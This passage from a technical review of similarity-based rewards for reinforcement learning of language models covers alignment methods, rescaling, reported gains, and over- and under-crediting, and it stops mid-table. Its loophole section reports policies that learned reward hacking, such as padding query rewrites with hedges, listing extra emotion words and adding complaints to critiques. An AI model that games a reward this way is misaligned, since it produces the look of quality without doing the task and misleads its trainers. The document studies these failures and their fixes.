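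Hungarian matching ignores order. That suits the example, where the day and the closing time can come in either order, but it also does not penalize a conclusion that precedes its premises. Dynamic time warping (DTW) takes order into account. It finds the path through the table from the top left to the bottom right with the smallest total distance, summed over every cell visited, moving only right, down or diagonally. A step can belong to several pairs, so the policy may spread one reference step over two sentences. If the distance is 1 minus the score, the best path in the example is the diagonal, with a total of 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.0. If the policy had mentioned the day first, the total would have been 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9.

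Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, used DTW to train a model that answers questions about medical images. They measure the distance between the vectors of two steps, divide the total by the number of reference steps, and turn it into a reward with

R = e^(−distance)

With the example's distances, this formula would give 0.74 for the reference order and 0.51 for the swapped one. The final answer counts as the last step, and the path has to end at the last pair, so the method always compares the two final answers.

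In *MOSS-ChatV*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) use a looser form of DTW to train a model to predict what happens next in a video. The alignment path may begin and end anywhere in the generated text, so material before and after the matching part isn't penalized. They do this to avoid discouraging exploration, but it also lets the model add some padding without a penalty. They measure the distance between sentences with ROUGE, so it depends on shared words.

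Needleman-Wunsch alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences, matches steps one-to-one and in order. It can skip a step on either side for a penalty. In the example, the two strong pairs cross, so it keeps only one of them, along with the pair G3 and R3, for a total of 1.2 before penalties. Only one match reaches the minimum of 0.5, so precision, recall and F1 all fall to 1/3.

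The choice between these methods has made only a modest difference in direct comparisons. Gulluk and Gevaert's model reached an average accuracy of 68.9% with DTW, 67.2% with Needleman-Wunsch and 67.6% with both. Peh and colleagues compared Hungarian matching with a version that pairs steps by position. Hungarian matching scored 0.5 and 0.7 points higher on two benchmarks and the same on the third.

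### Rescaling

Scorers use different scales. Roitman's example code reads unbounded raw scores from an MS MARCO cross-encoder, PrefBERT's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and those of *Querit-Reranker* (2026) lie between −1 and 1. Some of these differences vanish in GRPO. Suppose every reward r in a group becomes ar + b, where a is positive. The mean μ becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation σ becomes aσ. If ε is the tiny constant in the denominator, the new advantage is

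A′ = (ar + b − aμ − b) / (aσ + ε) = (r − μ) / (σ + ε/a)

The added constant b cancels out, and the factor a only changes the effect of ε, which is negligible unless the scores in the group are almost identical. Querit-Reranker's unusual range is therefore harmless. Its score is the probability of high relevance, p, minus the probability of low relevance, 1 − p. This equals 2p − 1, so it would work just like p in GRPO. In Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by σ, the factor a multiplies every advantage, which is much like changing the learning rate.

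A sigmoid, however, changes the spacing of the scores. The table shows four rollouts with raw scores of 0, 2, 4 and 8.

| Reward | Values for the four rollouts | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0, 2, 4, 8 | −1.18, −0.51, +0.17, +1.52 |
| 0.075 × raw score + 0.30 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90 | −1.18, −0.51, +0.17, +1.52 |
| Sigmoid of the raw score | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98, 1.00 | −1.69, +0.20, +0.70, +0.79 |
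| Second row with a threshold of 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.20, 0.80 | −0.76, −0.76, −0.15, +1.68 |

Training discourages the second rollout if the rewards are raw scores, which put the most weight on the one outstanding response. It encourages that rollout if the scores first pass through a sigmoid, which puts the most weight on the one poor response instead. If the reranker was trained with a loss that only compares documents with each other, its training gives no reason to prefer either spacing of the scores.

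The last row uses a rule from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. For a similarity s and a threshold t,

R = 0 if s ≤ t

R = (s − t) / (1 − t) if s > t

They set t at a minimal level of adequacy that their model had reached after brief supervised training, so that the policy wouldn't learn from meaningless differences between poor outputs, which GRPO would otherwise magnify. With this threshold, the first two rollouts in the table no longer differ, and the third changes from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged. However, if every score in the group is at or below t, the policy learns nothing, as with exact match when every answer is wrong. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) applies a similar floor to the similarity between programs. It doubles the score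 and raises any result below 0.5 to 0.5.

Scale matters more when a system adds several rewards, because each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group. Cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.90 would have little influence beside an answer reward of 0 or 1. Pappone and colleagues add the similarity to other rewards, so their factor of 4 has an effect. Zhang and colleagues give similarity a weight of 1.5 and add a reward of 1 if the output stays in one language. Without the language check, their policy often produced a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese, which a multilingual encoder may still rate as similar to the reference.

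Peh and colleagues multiply instead:

R = α · format + answer · max(0, S − γ)

Here "answer" is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, S is the alignment score, α is a weight and γ is a threshold. Because the reward is a product, an added constant no longer cancels. If γ were 0.5, a correct answer with S = 0.7 would earn 0.2, and a correct answer with S = 0.5 would earn no more than a wrong one. Multiplying by "answer" means that a wrong answer gains nothing by resembling the reference, but also that correct steps in a failed response earn nothing. This reward therefore does not address the 49.9% that Xie and colleagues measured. Within a group of wrong answers, rewards can differ only because of format.

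### Reported gains

Five systems show what such rewards have achieved. The baselines differ in kind, so one can't compare the size of the gains across rows.

| System | Scorer | Task | Baseline | With the similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pappone and colleagues | Ready-made encoder, cosine similarity | Explaining answers to the Italian medical entrance exam | Elo 1467 (baseline model) | Elo 1554 |
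| Li and colleagues | PrefBERT, a cross-encoder trained on ratings | Open-ended questions | 37.8% of answers rated 4 or 5 by people (untrained policy) | 51.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Encoder trained on Tibetan and Chinese sentence pairs | Translation between Tibetan and Chinese | BLEU 0.395 (brief supervised training) | BLEU 0.452 |
| Gulluk and Gevaert | Ready-made sentence encoder with DTW | Questions about medical images | 65.9% accuracy (answer and format rewards) | 68.9% |
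| Peh and colleagues | Sentence encoder and box overlap with Hungarian matching | Spatial questions (EmbSpatial-Bench) | 49.0% accuracy (answer and format rewards) | 51.5% |

Gulluk and Gevaert have the cleanest comparison, because their two runs differ only in the DTW reward. Both runs kept the exact-match reward for the final answer. Adding the DTW reward raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. Models wrote the reference reasoning and another model checked each step, so good results apparently don't require references written by human experts.

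Accuracy in the Italian study also rose, from 46.5% for the baseline model to about 58%, but ROUGE and a language-model judge worked equally well as rewards, so the gain can hardly be due to the encoder in particular. Adding ROUGE to the encoder's reward slightly lowered the Elo rating, to 1542.

Four of the paper's authors produced the PrefBERT figures by rating answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. After training with BERTScore, the share of good answers was 41.5%, only a little above the untrained policy. The size of PrefBERT's advantage is uncertain because its published overall figure of 51% is lower than its figure on each of the three test sets (60%, 55% and 55%), which is impossible for an average.

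Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training on all of their data, and for translation it worked better than the similarity reward. It reached a BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences) of 0.601, and a GPT-5.2 judge preferred its translations in 59.2% of comparisons and the reward-trained policy's in 33.5%. For Tibetan headlines, the judge preferred the reward-trained policy, by 51.2% to 35.1%. Rewarding meaning may have helped more there because a headline can take many acceptable forms. After translation training, the reward-trained policy also retained more of its Chinese reading comprehension, scoring 47.0 against the supervised policy's 41.8.

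Peh and colleagues' results are mixed. H-GRPO raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.8% on RoboSpatial and from 69.0% to 69.3% on CV-Bench, both smaller gains than the one in the table. A two-stage version, which began with fixed matching and then switched to Hungarian matching, produced the steps that agreed best with the references on all three benchmarks. It also had the highest accuracy on two of them, but on RoboSpatial its accuracy was only 67.8%, below that of the policy trained on answers and format alone. Across individual RoboSpatial questions, the similarity of the intermediate answers to the references had almost no correlation with a correct final answer (between −0.04 and 0.06, depending on the version). On EmbSpatial-Bench the correlation was still weak, between 0.17 and 0.21.

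Tao and colleagues report the largest gain, from 67% to about 87% on their own video-prediction test. Their model had trained on other videos from the same dataset, so practice at the task probably explains much of the gain. On MVBench, a general video benchmark, accuracy rose only from 67.1% to 67.6%.

Most of these systems checked the final answer separately from the similarity score. Pappone and colleagues, Gulluk and Gevaert, Peh and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues all did this. The similarity reward then mainly ranked responses that already agreed on the answer, which is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The exceptions, PrefBERT and the Tibetan encoder, both had training suited to their task.

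### Off-the-shelf cross-encoders as the reward

There is little direct evidence on using off-the-shelf cross-encoders as rewards. Of the five systems in the table, only PrefBERT uses a cross-encoder, and Li and colleagues trained it to provide rewards. In the clearest example of an unmodified cross-encoder, Xu and colleagues used one to reward a policy for matching known good steps in household tasks. Su and colleagues also used a reranker's score as a reward, but their reranker compared Thai text with its Chinese source.

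*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses HHEM-2.1, a published model that judges whether a text supports a sentence, to score each sentence of the policy's reasoning +1 or −1 against the source text in the prompt. The reward therefore measures faithfulness to that text, not agreement with a reference solution. The method also needed a penalty for redundant sentences, because the policy learned to earn rewards with correct statements that added nothing.

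Work on search sometimes uses a reranker to compute the reward without using its score directly. In *QReason* (2026), a policy rewrites a search query, a fixed reranker orders the passages for the new query, and the reward measures how well that order agrees with known relevance labels. A second reward checks the rewritten query against passages known to be relevant, since the policy might otherwise adapt to that one reranker. *Re³Rank* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the policy writes reasoning to guide a frozen reranker. Although the reward was graded, all eight rollouts received the same value in 73% of groups. Even after training was restricted to 6,633 prompts with more room for improvement, the average reward stayed at around 0.60 for all 200 updates.

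Off-the-shelf cross-encoders are more common in evaluation than as training rewards. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) covers several that check a reasoning step against the question or earlier steps.

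## Over-crediting: high scores for wrong answers

Since GRPO learns only from differences within a group, the advantage gives an exact definition of over-crediting. Let the oracle reward be the reward that a perfectly accurate checker would give. The over-crediting of a wrong response i is then

O_i = A_i(scorer) − A_i(oracle)

or how much its advantage exceeds the one it deserves. Take again a group of eight rollouts in which the two right ones deserve an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Now suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to the two right rollouts, 0.9 to one of the wrong ones and 0.3 to the other five. All three high scorers get +1.29 and the rest get −0.77. Training now reinforces a response that it should have discouraged, and it reinforces the two right ones less than before. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so extra credit for one response always comes at the expense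 of others.

A lenient scorer adds the same amount to every response in the group, so O_i is zero, even if the scorer is lenient on one prompt and harsh on another. But leniency can cause over-crediting if the reward has a ceiling or a pass mark, because right and wrong responses can then receive the same reward.

Reward hacking is over-crediting that the policy has learned to trigger. A scorer may overrate "The pharmacy closes at nine in the evening" even if the policy never writes that sentence. If the policy writes it and gets a positive advantage, it becomes more likely to give that answer to that question. A habit that raises scores on many prompts, such as adding more keywords, is reinforced on all of them and should be much easier to learn.

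### Near misses

Suppose the reference is "Members may borrow the laptops in the Leeds library, except on Sundays." The table gives the word-overlap F1 between this sentence and five responses.

| Response | Error | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Members may not borrow the laptops in the Leeds library, except on Sundays. | added negation | 0.96 |
| Members may borrow the laptops in the York library, except on Sundays. | wrong name | 0.92 |
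| Members may borrow the laptops in the Leeds library. | missing exception | 0.86 |
| The Leeds library lends laptops to its members, so members may borrow one on Sundays. | wrong conclusion | 0.67 |
| The Leeds library lends its laptops to members from Monday to Saturday. | none | 0.42 |

The only correct response ranks last. Word overlap is a crude scorer. A cross-encoder can use much more information because it reads the two sentences together and can relate "not" to "borrow", but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

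### Passages that differ by a negation

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) tested this for search models in *NevIR*. They paired paragraphs that contain a negation with edited versions that change or remove it. In one pair, both paragraphs say that cheaper steel alloys replaced nickel in coins, but the first says "except in the United States and Canada" and the second says "throughout" those countries. For each paragraph, crowdworkers wrote a question that the other could not answer, here which countries did not replace nickel and which did. They could not use words that appeared in only one of the paragraphs, so matching keywords hardly helps. The test set has 1,383 pairs. The paragraphs are about 115 words long and usually differ in five to ten words.

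A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both questions. Random ranking would achieve this 25% of the time. A model that ignores the difference and prefers the same paragraph for both questions gets no credit, so a model can score well below chance.

In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) obtained nearly the same scores for the original models and also tested newer ones.

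| Type of model | Pairs right, original models | Pairs right, models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoders | 6.8–11.1% | 6.8–39.0% |
| ColBERT (compares token vectors) | 13.0–19.7% | none |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4–50.6% | 31.6–65.2% |
| Language models that order a list | none | 11.4–77.3% |
| Random ranking | 25% | 25% |
| People | 100% | not repeated |

Cross-encoders do clearly better than bi-encoders here, but most of them still get more pairs wrong than right. For a reward, how often a model ranks two responses correctly for a single question also matters. If a model gets both questions right in a fraction P of the pairs, its accuracy on single questions is between P and (1 + P)/2, because it gets at most one of the two questions right in each remaining pair. The default version of the reranker MonoT5 has a P of 34.9%, so it ranks the responses correctly for at most 67% of single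 questions. The upper limit is 83% for the best cross-encoder of 2025 and 56%, barely better than chance, for the best of the original bi-encoders.

Among the original cross-encoders, larger models scored higher on NevIR. MonoT5 rose from 27.7% with 61 million parameters to 50.6% with 2.85 billion. A model with 355 million parameters trained on the STS Benchmark, like the one behind SAS, scored 24.9%, which is chance level. An entailment model scored 30.2%, little better than chance, even though its training data included a label for contradictions. However, that model learned to compare statements, and one of the two texts in NevIR is a question.

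When cross-encoders ranked the same paragraph first for both questions, they mostly chose the one with the negation, whereas bi-encoders had no strong preference. Cross-encoders therefore seem to detect the negation but often fail to relate it to the question. ColBERT's errors are simpler to explain. It matches each question token to the most similar document token, and in all the examples that Weller and colleagues inspected from its first version, no question token had a negation word as its closest match. BERTScore's recall works the same way, so it can easily miss a "not" that appears only in the response. Its precision includes the "not", but only as one token among many.

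The newer results show that a small cross-encoder can do much better. The best one, a multilingual reranker from the company Jina, scored 65.2% with only 278 million parameters, while RankLlama scored 31.6% with 7 billion. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina's model saw more or better examples of negation in training, but its training data are not public. Anyone who picks an off-the-shelf reranker by its size or search performance could therefore get one that handles negation at close to chance level.

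The highest scores came from general language models that read both paragraphs in one prompt and put them in order. GPT-4o reached 70.1%, and 76.9% with five worked examples in the prompt. The reasoning model o3-mini reached 77.3% without examples. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better. The language models also had an advantage over a cross-encoder, which scores each paragraph without seeing the other.

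The 100% for people comes from three annotators who each ranked ten pairs, so it should be treated with some caution. Some of GPT-4o's and o3-mini's errors involved harder cases, such as whether an invitation to an "informal" exhibition counts as official, and people might disagree about these too. Van den Elsen and colleagues also point out that NevIR has no control condition to test how well the models rank similar paragraphs without a negation. Part of the failure could therefore be due to unfamiliar texts. Judging whether a paragraph answers a question also differs somewhat from judging whether a response agrees with a reference, although a reranker used as a reward would have to make the same kind of distinction.

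### Different names, similar vectors

The evidence for names is less direct. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) compared nine similarity measures for use in a reward. A small language model reads a response and guesses the instruction that produced it, and the reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. The theory is that a response that misses the point will lead to a wrong guess. The test was to pick the best of four responses, so chance is 25%.

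Word overlap did best, with an average accuracy of 37.4% across four sizes of the guessing model. BERTScore reached 36.1%, ROUGE-L 35.2% and BLEU 34.9%. A 32-billion-parameter language model that rated the similarity directly got 31.8%, while the guessing models got 21.0% when they rated it themselves. Cosine similarity between text embeddings from RoBERTa-Large, a general-purpose encoder, gave 27.7%.

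After examining examples by hand, they suggested that embedding similarity stays too high when key words change. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar vectors because both are large American cities that appear in similar contexts, but swapping one for the other changes what an instruction asks for. Word overlap treats the two names as completely different. Similarly, "List three causes of the French Revolution" is close in meaning to a request for an overview of the revolution with a focus on its causes, but a response to the second doesn't satisfy the first.

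This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it separately, and the city names are an illustration without measured scores. BERTScore also uses embeddings, and it beat BLEU and ROUGE-L and came within 1.3 points of word overlap. The other embedding method, which encodes a whole text as one vector, did much worse than word overlap. The comparison included no cross-encoder. It also used short texts, which favour word overlap. If the whole answer is a city, a wrong city gets an overlap of zero, but in a longer sentence it barely lowers the score, as in the York library example.

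### When the policy finds the loophole

The failures so far concern fixed texts. In training, the policy writes the texts, and three systems show what it can learn to do.

In the first, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries on a short-video platform. The model sees the query and the video that the user watched just before it, and writes a more specific query. The reward comes from the platform's own relevance model, which scores how well the rewrite matches certain videos. Leaving out a small factor for randomly chosen videos, it is

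R = P^1.1 / N

where P is the average relevance to videos that users tended to click and N is the average relevance to videos that they tended to ignore.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week while the reward kept improving. The policy had learned to hedge by adding clauses that covered several possible intentions. A query such as "jaguar speed" might become "jaguar running speed in the wild or Jaguar car top speed" (an invented example). The relevance model slightly favoured texts that shared more keywords with a video, and the clicked videos typically covered more intentions than the ignored ones, so hedging raised P and left N almost unchanged. A second flaw hid the problem. Rewrites were cut off at 30 tokens and the relevance model scored only the text up to that point, so a rewrite that ran on until the cutoff was not penalised.

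Their remedy multiplies the reward by two factors:

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 · 0.98^c

Here L is the length in tokens, and c is 1 if the rewrite hit the token limit and 0 otherwise. For a rewrite that hits the limit at 30 tokens, the two factors together come to 0.97, a loss of only 3%. This small penalty still had an effect, perhaps because the method trains on pairs of rewrites for the same query, and a small difference can decide which one counts as better. In a comparison on the same week of data, the penalty reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. The average relevance to clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so padding had not been the best way to get a high relevance score.

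The reward didn't reflect any of these problems, which Wen and colleagues noticed because they tracked length and cut-off rewrites separately. They later made such measures a condition for releasing each weekly update. Over five months, this rule blocked four of 20 candidate models, three of them only because of the extra measures. They don't describe their relevance model, which combines text and video, as a cross-encoder. But one would also expect a bias towards keywords from a reranker that works largely like BM25.

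The second case involves recall, the share of a person's points that a model also makes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to judge which of two responses is better and to explain why. A language model compared the points in the model's critique with those in a person's critique. To choose a measure, they tested several on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. Recall was the most accurate, with 46 of 49 right, but they chose F1, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking.

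Recall does not penalize extra complaints. Suppose the person made two points. A critique that lists ten complaints, including those two, has a recall of 1, while a critique that makes one of the two points and nothing else has a recall of 0.5. F1 reverses the order, giving the long list 0.33 and the short critique 0.67. A fixed set of critiques may contain few such lists, so recall looks accurate, but using it as the reward pushes the policy to produce more of them. So although recall agreed best with the labels, beating the best F1 result by only one critique, it was not the best measure to train on.

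In the third case, the reward already used F1. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with GRPO to name the emotions of people in video clips, without limiting it to a fixed list of words. So that "joyful" counts as a match for "happy", the reward reduces words to their base form, merges synonyms, and then groups related emotions into broader categories. It does this with five different groupings, calculates F1 over the distinct categories in each, and averages the results.

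The policy began to produce long lists of emotion words, since each extra word was another chance of a match. Padding an answer normally lowers its precision, and therefore its F1, but here synonyms were merged into one category before the words were counted. If the reference is "happy" and the model answers "joyful, cheerful, delighted", all three words count as one and F1 is still 1.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward when the number of predicted words n exceeds the number of reference words m:

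1 / (n − m + 1),  m / n,  log m / log n

With three reference words and six predicted words, the factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. The third is usually the mildest, but with only one reference word it is the harshest, because log 1 is zero and a single extra word reduces the reward to zero. All three penalties stopped the long lists, but the first also made the reward deteriorate during training. The test scores were 67.6, 67.8 and 68.1 with the penalties and 68.4 without one. Repeated runs suggest that the differences between the penalties are mostly noise. The slightly higher score without a penalty is hard to interpret because the test used the same measure that the policy had learned to exploit.

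### What each fix leaves open

Replacing recall with F1 keeps a model from scoring well by saying everything in the hope that something matches, as long as every statement counts separately. Other parts of the reward can undo this. Wang, Wang and colleagues turn F1 into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. A critique that contains both of a person's two points can add three unfounded complaints and still pass, with an F1 of 0.57. They also have the language model discard minor complaints before the comparison, to concentrate on the main points. Padding a critique with trivial complaints therefore probably doesn't lower its reward, just as padding with synonyms didn't when synonyms were merged.

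One-to-one matching limits the credit for repetition. It would have helped with the emotion labels if the reward had applied it to the original words. "Joyful, cheerful, delighted" would then have one matched word and two unmatched, giving a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. But one-to-one matching alone doesn't penalize unmatched items. If the reward were recall, the policy could still add new guesses until each reference step had a match.

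Length penalties work even when the scorer doesn't lower the score for padding, because they don't depend on the scorer, but they don't prevent short hedging. A 25-token rewrite can include two intentions without being penalized, and a policy allowed to name three emotions can choose three unrelated ones to cover more possibilities. Length penalties also reduce the reward for correct responses that need more words than the reference.

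Repetition checks catch a policy that copies its own sentences or the prompt, but paraphrasing easily gets around a check for identical wording. Wang, Brahman and colleagues considered this weakness in their own reward, which a response could raise by repeating the instruction. They dismissed verbatim copies as trivial to detect and tested a harder attack, using another model to paraphrase the instruction and inserting the paraphrase into a bad response. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of the language-model judges in the comparison, which were tested with separate attacks.

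These fixes count, match or measure statements, but none of them checks whether a statement is true. In the pharmacy example, the reference steps are "Today is Saturday", "The pharmacy closes at six on Saturdays" and "So Anna cannot collect it at 18:30". Suppose the policy copies the first two and ends with "So Anna can collect it at 18:30". Its answer has the right number of steps and the right length, repeats nothing, and pairs each step with a different reference step. If the scorer gives the last pair 0.8, above the minimum of 0.5, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. The reward could fall only if that pair scored low, and its two sentences differ only in "can" and "cannot".

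## Under-crediting: low scores for correct answers

Under-crediting is the mirror image of over-crediting. For a correct response i it is

U_i = A_i(oracle) − A_i(scorer)

or how far its advantage falls short of the one it deserves. Take again eight rollouts, two of them right. One of these uses the reference's wording and scores 0.9. The other makes the same point in different words and scores 0.3, as do the six wrong ones. The first gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The paraphrase deserved +1.73, so its under-crediting is 2.11, and training now discourages it exactly as much as the wrong answers. Equal harshness towards the whole group, like equal leniency, does no harm.

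### Sources of under-crediting

| What differs from the reference | Example of a correct response | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "You can collect your prescription until 18:00", when the reference has the pharmacy closing at six | a better matcher |
| Length | "No", when the reference is a full sentence | a matcher that also reads the question |
| How the steps are cut or ordered | all the reference steps in one sentence | a different alignment method |
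| Choice among several right answers | Budapest, when the reference is Vienna | more references, or a check that needs none |
| Content that the reference lacks or gets wrong | the right closing time, when the reference has an old one | a corrected reference |
| Route to the answer | a valid argument from other facts | references for other routes, or a check of the conclusion |

The first three are faults in the comparison, and the last three are faults in the reference. A better matcher doesn't fix a faulty reference and can make the under-crediting worse. For example, Budapest would lose the partial credit that a crude scorer gives it for shared words.

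In the question about Anna's prescription, a correct response can score lower than a wrong one because its reasoning differs from the reference, even when every pair of steps is scored correctly. The reference uses three steps, based on the day of the week and the closing time, to conclude that Anna cannot collect the prescription at 18:30. A response might reach the same conclusion from a notice on the door that lists 17:45 as the last collection time. Only its conclusion has a match, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. A response that copies the first two reference steps but wrongly concludes that Anna can collect the prescription gets 0.67, even though its conclusion earns no credit.

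Under-crediting is easier to address when a response divides the argument into different steps from the reference. If a response puts the whole reference argument into one sentence, one-to-one matching can match that sentence to only one of the three reference steps, so F1 is at most 0.50. Dynamic time warping would let the sentence match all three, but it also reduces the penalty for repetition.

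### Which correct answers a similarity model misses

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, examined the errors of SAS, the off-the-shelf cross-encoder trained on the STS Benchmark. They used the same three datasets as SAS's creators, after removing duplicates and vague questions and correcting some labels. In NQ-open, where the labels record whether a model's answer was right, they looked for the reasons SAS gave very low scores to correct answers. The table lists some of the reasons they found.

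| Type | Reference | Correct answer | Fault of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | OWN | Oprah Winfrey Network | matcher |
| Alias | Randall Flagg | Walter Padick | matcher |
| Description of a person | the father of the radio | Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi | matcher |
| Medical term | shoulder blade | scapula | matcher |
| Several right answers (a city in the Midwest) | Des Moines | Kansas City | reference |
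| Incomplete reference (First Amendment rights) | religion | freedom of the press | reference |
| Wrong reference (a person who cannot speak) | sign language | mute | reference |

The largest group of errors involved names (including place names), synonyms and different descriptions of the same thing. SAS handled some common abbreviations well, giving "the NFL" 0.90 against "National Football League". Its scores for numbers were erratic. The pair "11" and "eleven" scored 0.09, but the reverse order scored 0.89. Using the higher of the two scores as the reward would fix this case, but it would double the compute and also give wrong answers the higher of their two scores.

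On SQuAD, where the labels record only similarity, SAS scores disagreed completely with the annotators' labels on 16 of 939 pairs. Nine of these were pairs labelled equivalent that SAS scored below 0.25, and at least one of the nine appears to be mislabelled. Under-crediting therefore looks like a smaller problem when a similarity model is tested on similarity than when it is tested on correctness.

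The advantage of SAS, a cross-encoder, also depends on the choice of correlation statistic. The paper that introduced SAS reported Pearson correlations, which put it ahead of the alternatives in every comparison. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus calculated rank correlations, which ignore the distances between scores. For NQ-open answers that shared some words with the reference, SAS was still well ahead, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.45 for both a bi-encoder and BERTScore with a similarity-trained model. It lost that advantage for answers that shared no words with the reference, where a word-overlap score is useless and a semantic one is most needed. For those answers, SAS reached only 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the bi-encoder and 0.23 for BERTScore.

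They also tried to improve the matchers with further training. Training on 39,593 pairs of names, some of them aliases of the same person, raised the bi-encoder from 0.21 to 0.25 on answers without shared words and BERTScore from 0.23 to 0.26. Training on pairs such as "11" and "eleven" brought no significant improvement. Leaving out questions with a number in the reference lowered SAS's correlation on NQ-open, which suggests that numbers weren't the main reason for its weakness there. These gains show that better matchers are possible, but they are small, and learning aliases doesn't help when an answer is incomplete, such as "religion" for a question about the First Amendment.

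### A reward that didn't follow the content

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used such a measure as a training target. Their model reads one vector from inside a language model and tries to reconstruct the text that the language model had just processed. For each text, they sampled eight reconstructions, paired a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't compute advantages as GRPO does.

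They compared BERTScore with two judgments of content, one for gist and one for detail. In each, a 32-billion-parameter language model answered a question about the original text using only the reconstruction, and a judge checked the answer against the original. Each run had about 18,000 training pairs, and the test set had 1,560 texts.

| Training signal | BERTScore | Gist preserved | Detail preserved |
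|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist judgments | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail judgments | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged and lowered the two content measures by 0.007 and 0.003. These drops are probably noise, because the gains varied by about 0.01 when Zhao and colleagues repeated their main method with five random seeds. The safer conclusion is that the model learned nothing useful about content from the BERTScore preferences. It is unclear why training on them didn't even raise BERTScore.

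The other two rows are far outside that noise. Reconstructions that preserved more of the content had lower BERTScores, so using BERTScore as a reward would have discouraged them. Part of their lower score may be deserved, because after training on gist judgments, the reconstructions matched fewer of the original's names and numbers (an F1 of 0.201, down from 0.232), and the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The same language model supplied the training judgments and the test scores, which may exaggerate the gains.

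### Rewarding the probability of the reference

One way to avoid comparing two wordings is to ignore the answer that the policy wrote. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the policy write its reasoning z for a question x, put the reference answer y* in place of the policy's own answer, and use the probability of that reference as the reward:

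R = π(y* | x, z)

VeriFree gives a high reward when the reasoning leads naturally to the reference answer. It needs no separate scorer, and one forward pass gives the probability of that answer.

VeriFree's reward is π(y* | x, z), the policy's probability of writing the reference answer y* after prompt x and reasoning z. When only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same average as exact match. Like exact match, it therefore under-credits correct answers written in other forms. If the reference is "8/5" and the policy's reasoning leads it to write "1.6", the reward is low. The update also directly raises the probability of the reference string, in proportion to the reward.

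Zhou and colleagues tested how much under-crediting affects training. They collected equivalent forms of the answers to a set of mathematics problems and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with and without them. The extra forms improved results only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, their 8-billion-parameter policy scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% after training with a verifier model. But they had kept only training answers shorter than seven tokens, and a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a policy has learned to favor one phrasing.

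Long answers tend to score low because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.26 and a 50-token answer has a probability of about 0.000014. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that using this probability as the reward gives no learning signal when it is almost zero, and discusses using its logarithm instead.

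*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In its example, the tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. The first may be low because the policy would have begun with a synonym. Raising it to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but changes the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning. That score is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so in GRPO the subtraction matters only because *RLPR* then sets negative results to zero.

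According to Gupta and Joshi, the mean probability ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a verifier model and 61% for a rule-based checker. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained by Yu and colleagues averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for VeriFree and 52.0% for a system with a trained verifier. Averaging therefore seems to remove much of the penalty for synonyms. It does not fix the low score for "Budapest", because reasoning that leads to that answer makes "Vienna" less likely.

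### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the policy's own answer back into the calculation. Their reward, CER, is high if the reasoning that tends to produce the policy's answer a also tends to produce the reference a*. For M sampled solutions s_1 to s_M to the same question,

R(a) = Σ π(a | s_j) · π(a* | s_j) / Σ π(a | s_j)

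CER takes a weighted average of the reference answer's probability, giving more weight to solutions that make the answer *a* more likely. GRPO-style training already samples several solutions, so CER can reuse them.

Suppose the reference is "six" and there are three solutions. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | CER |
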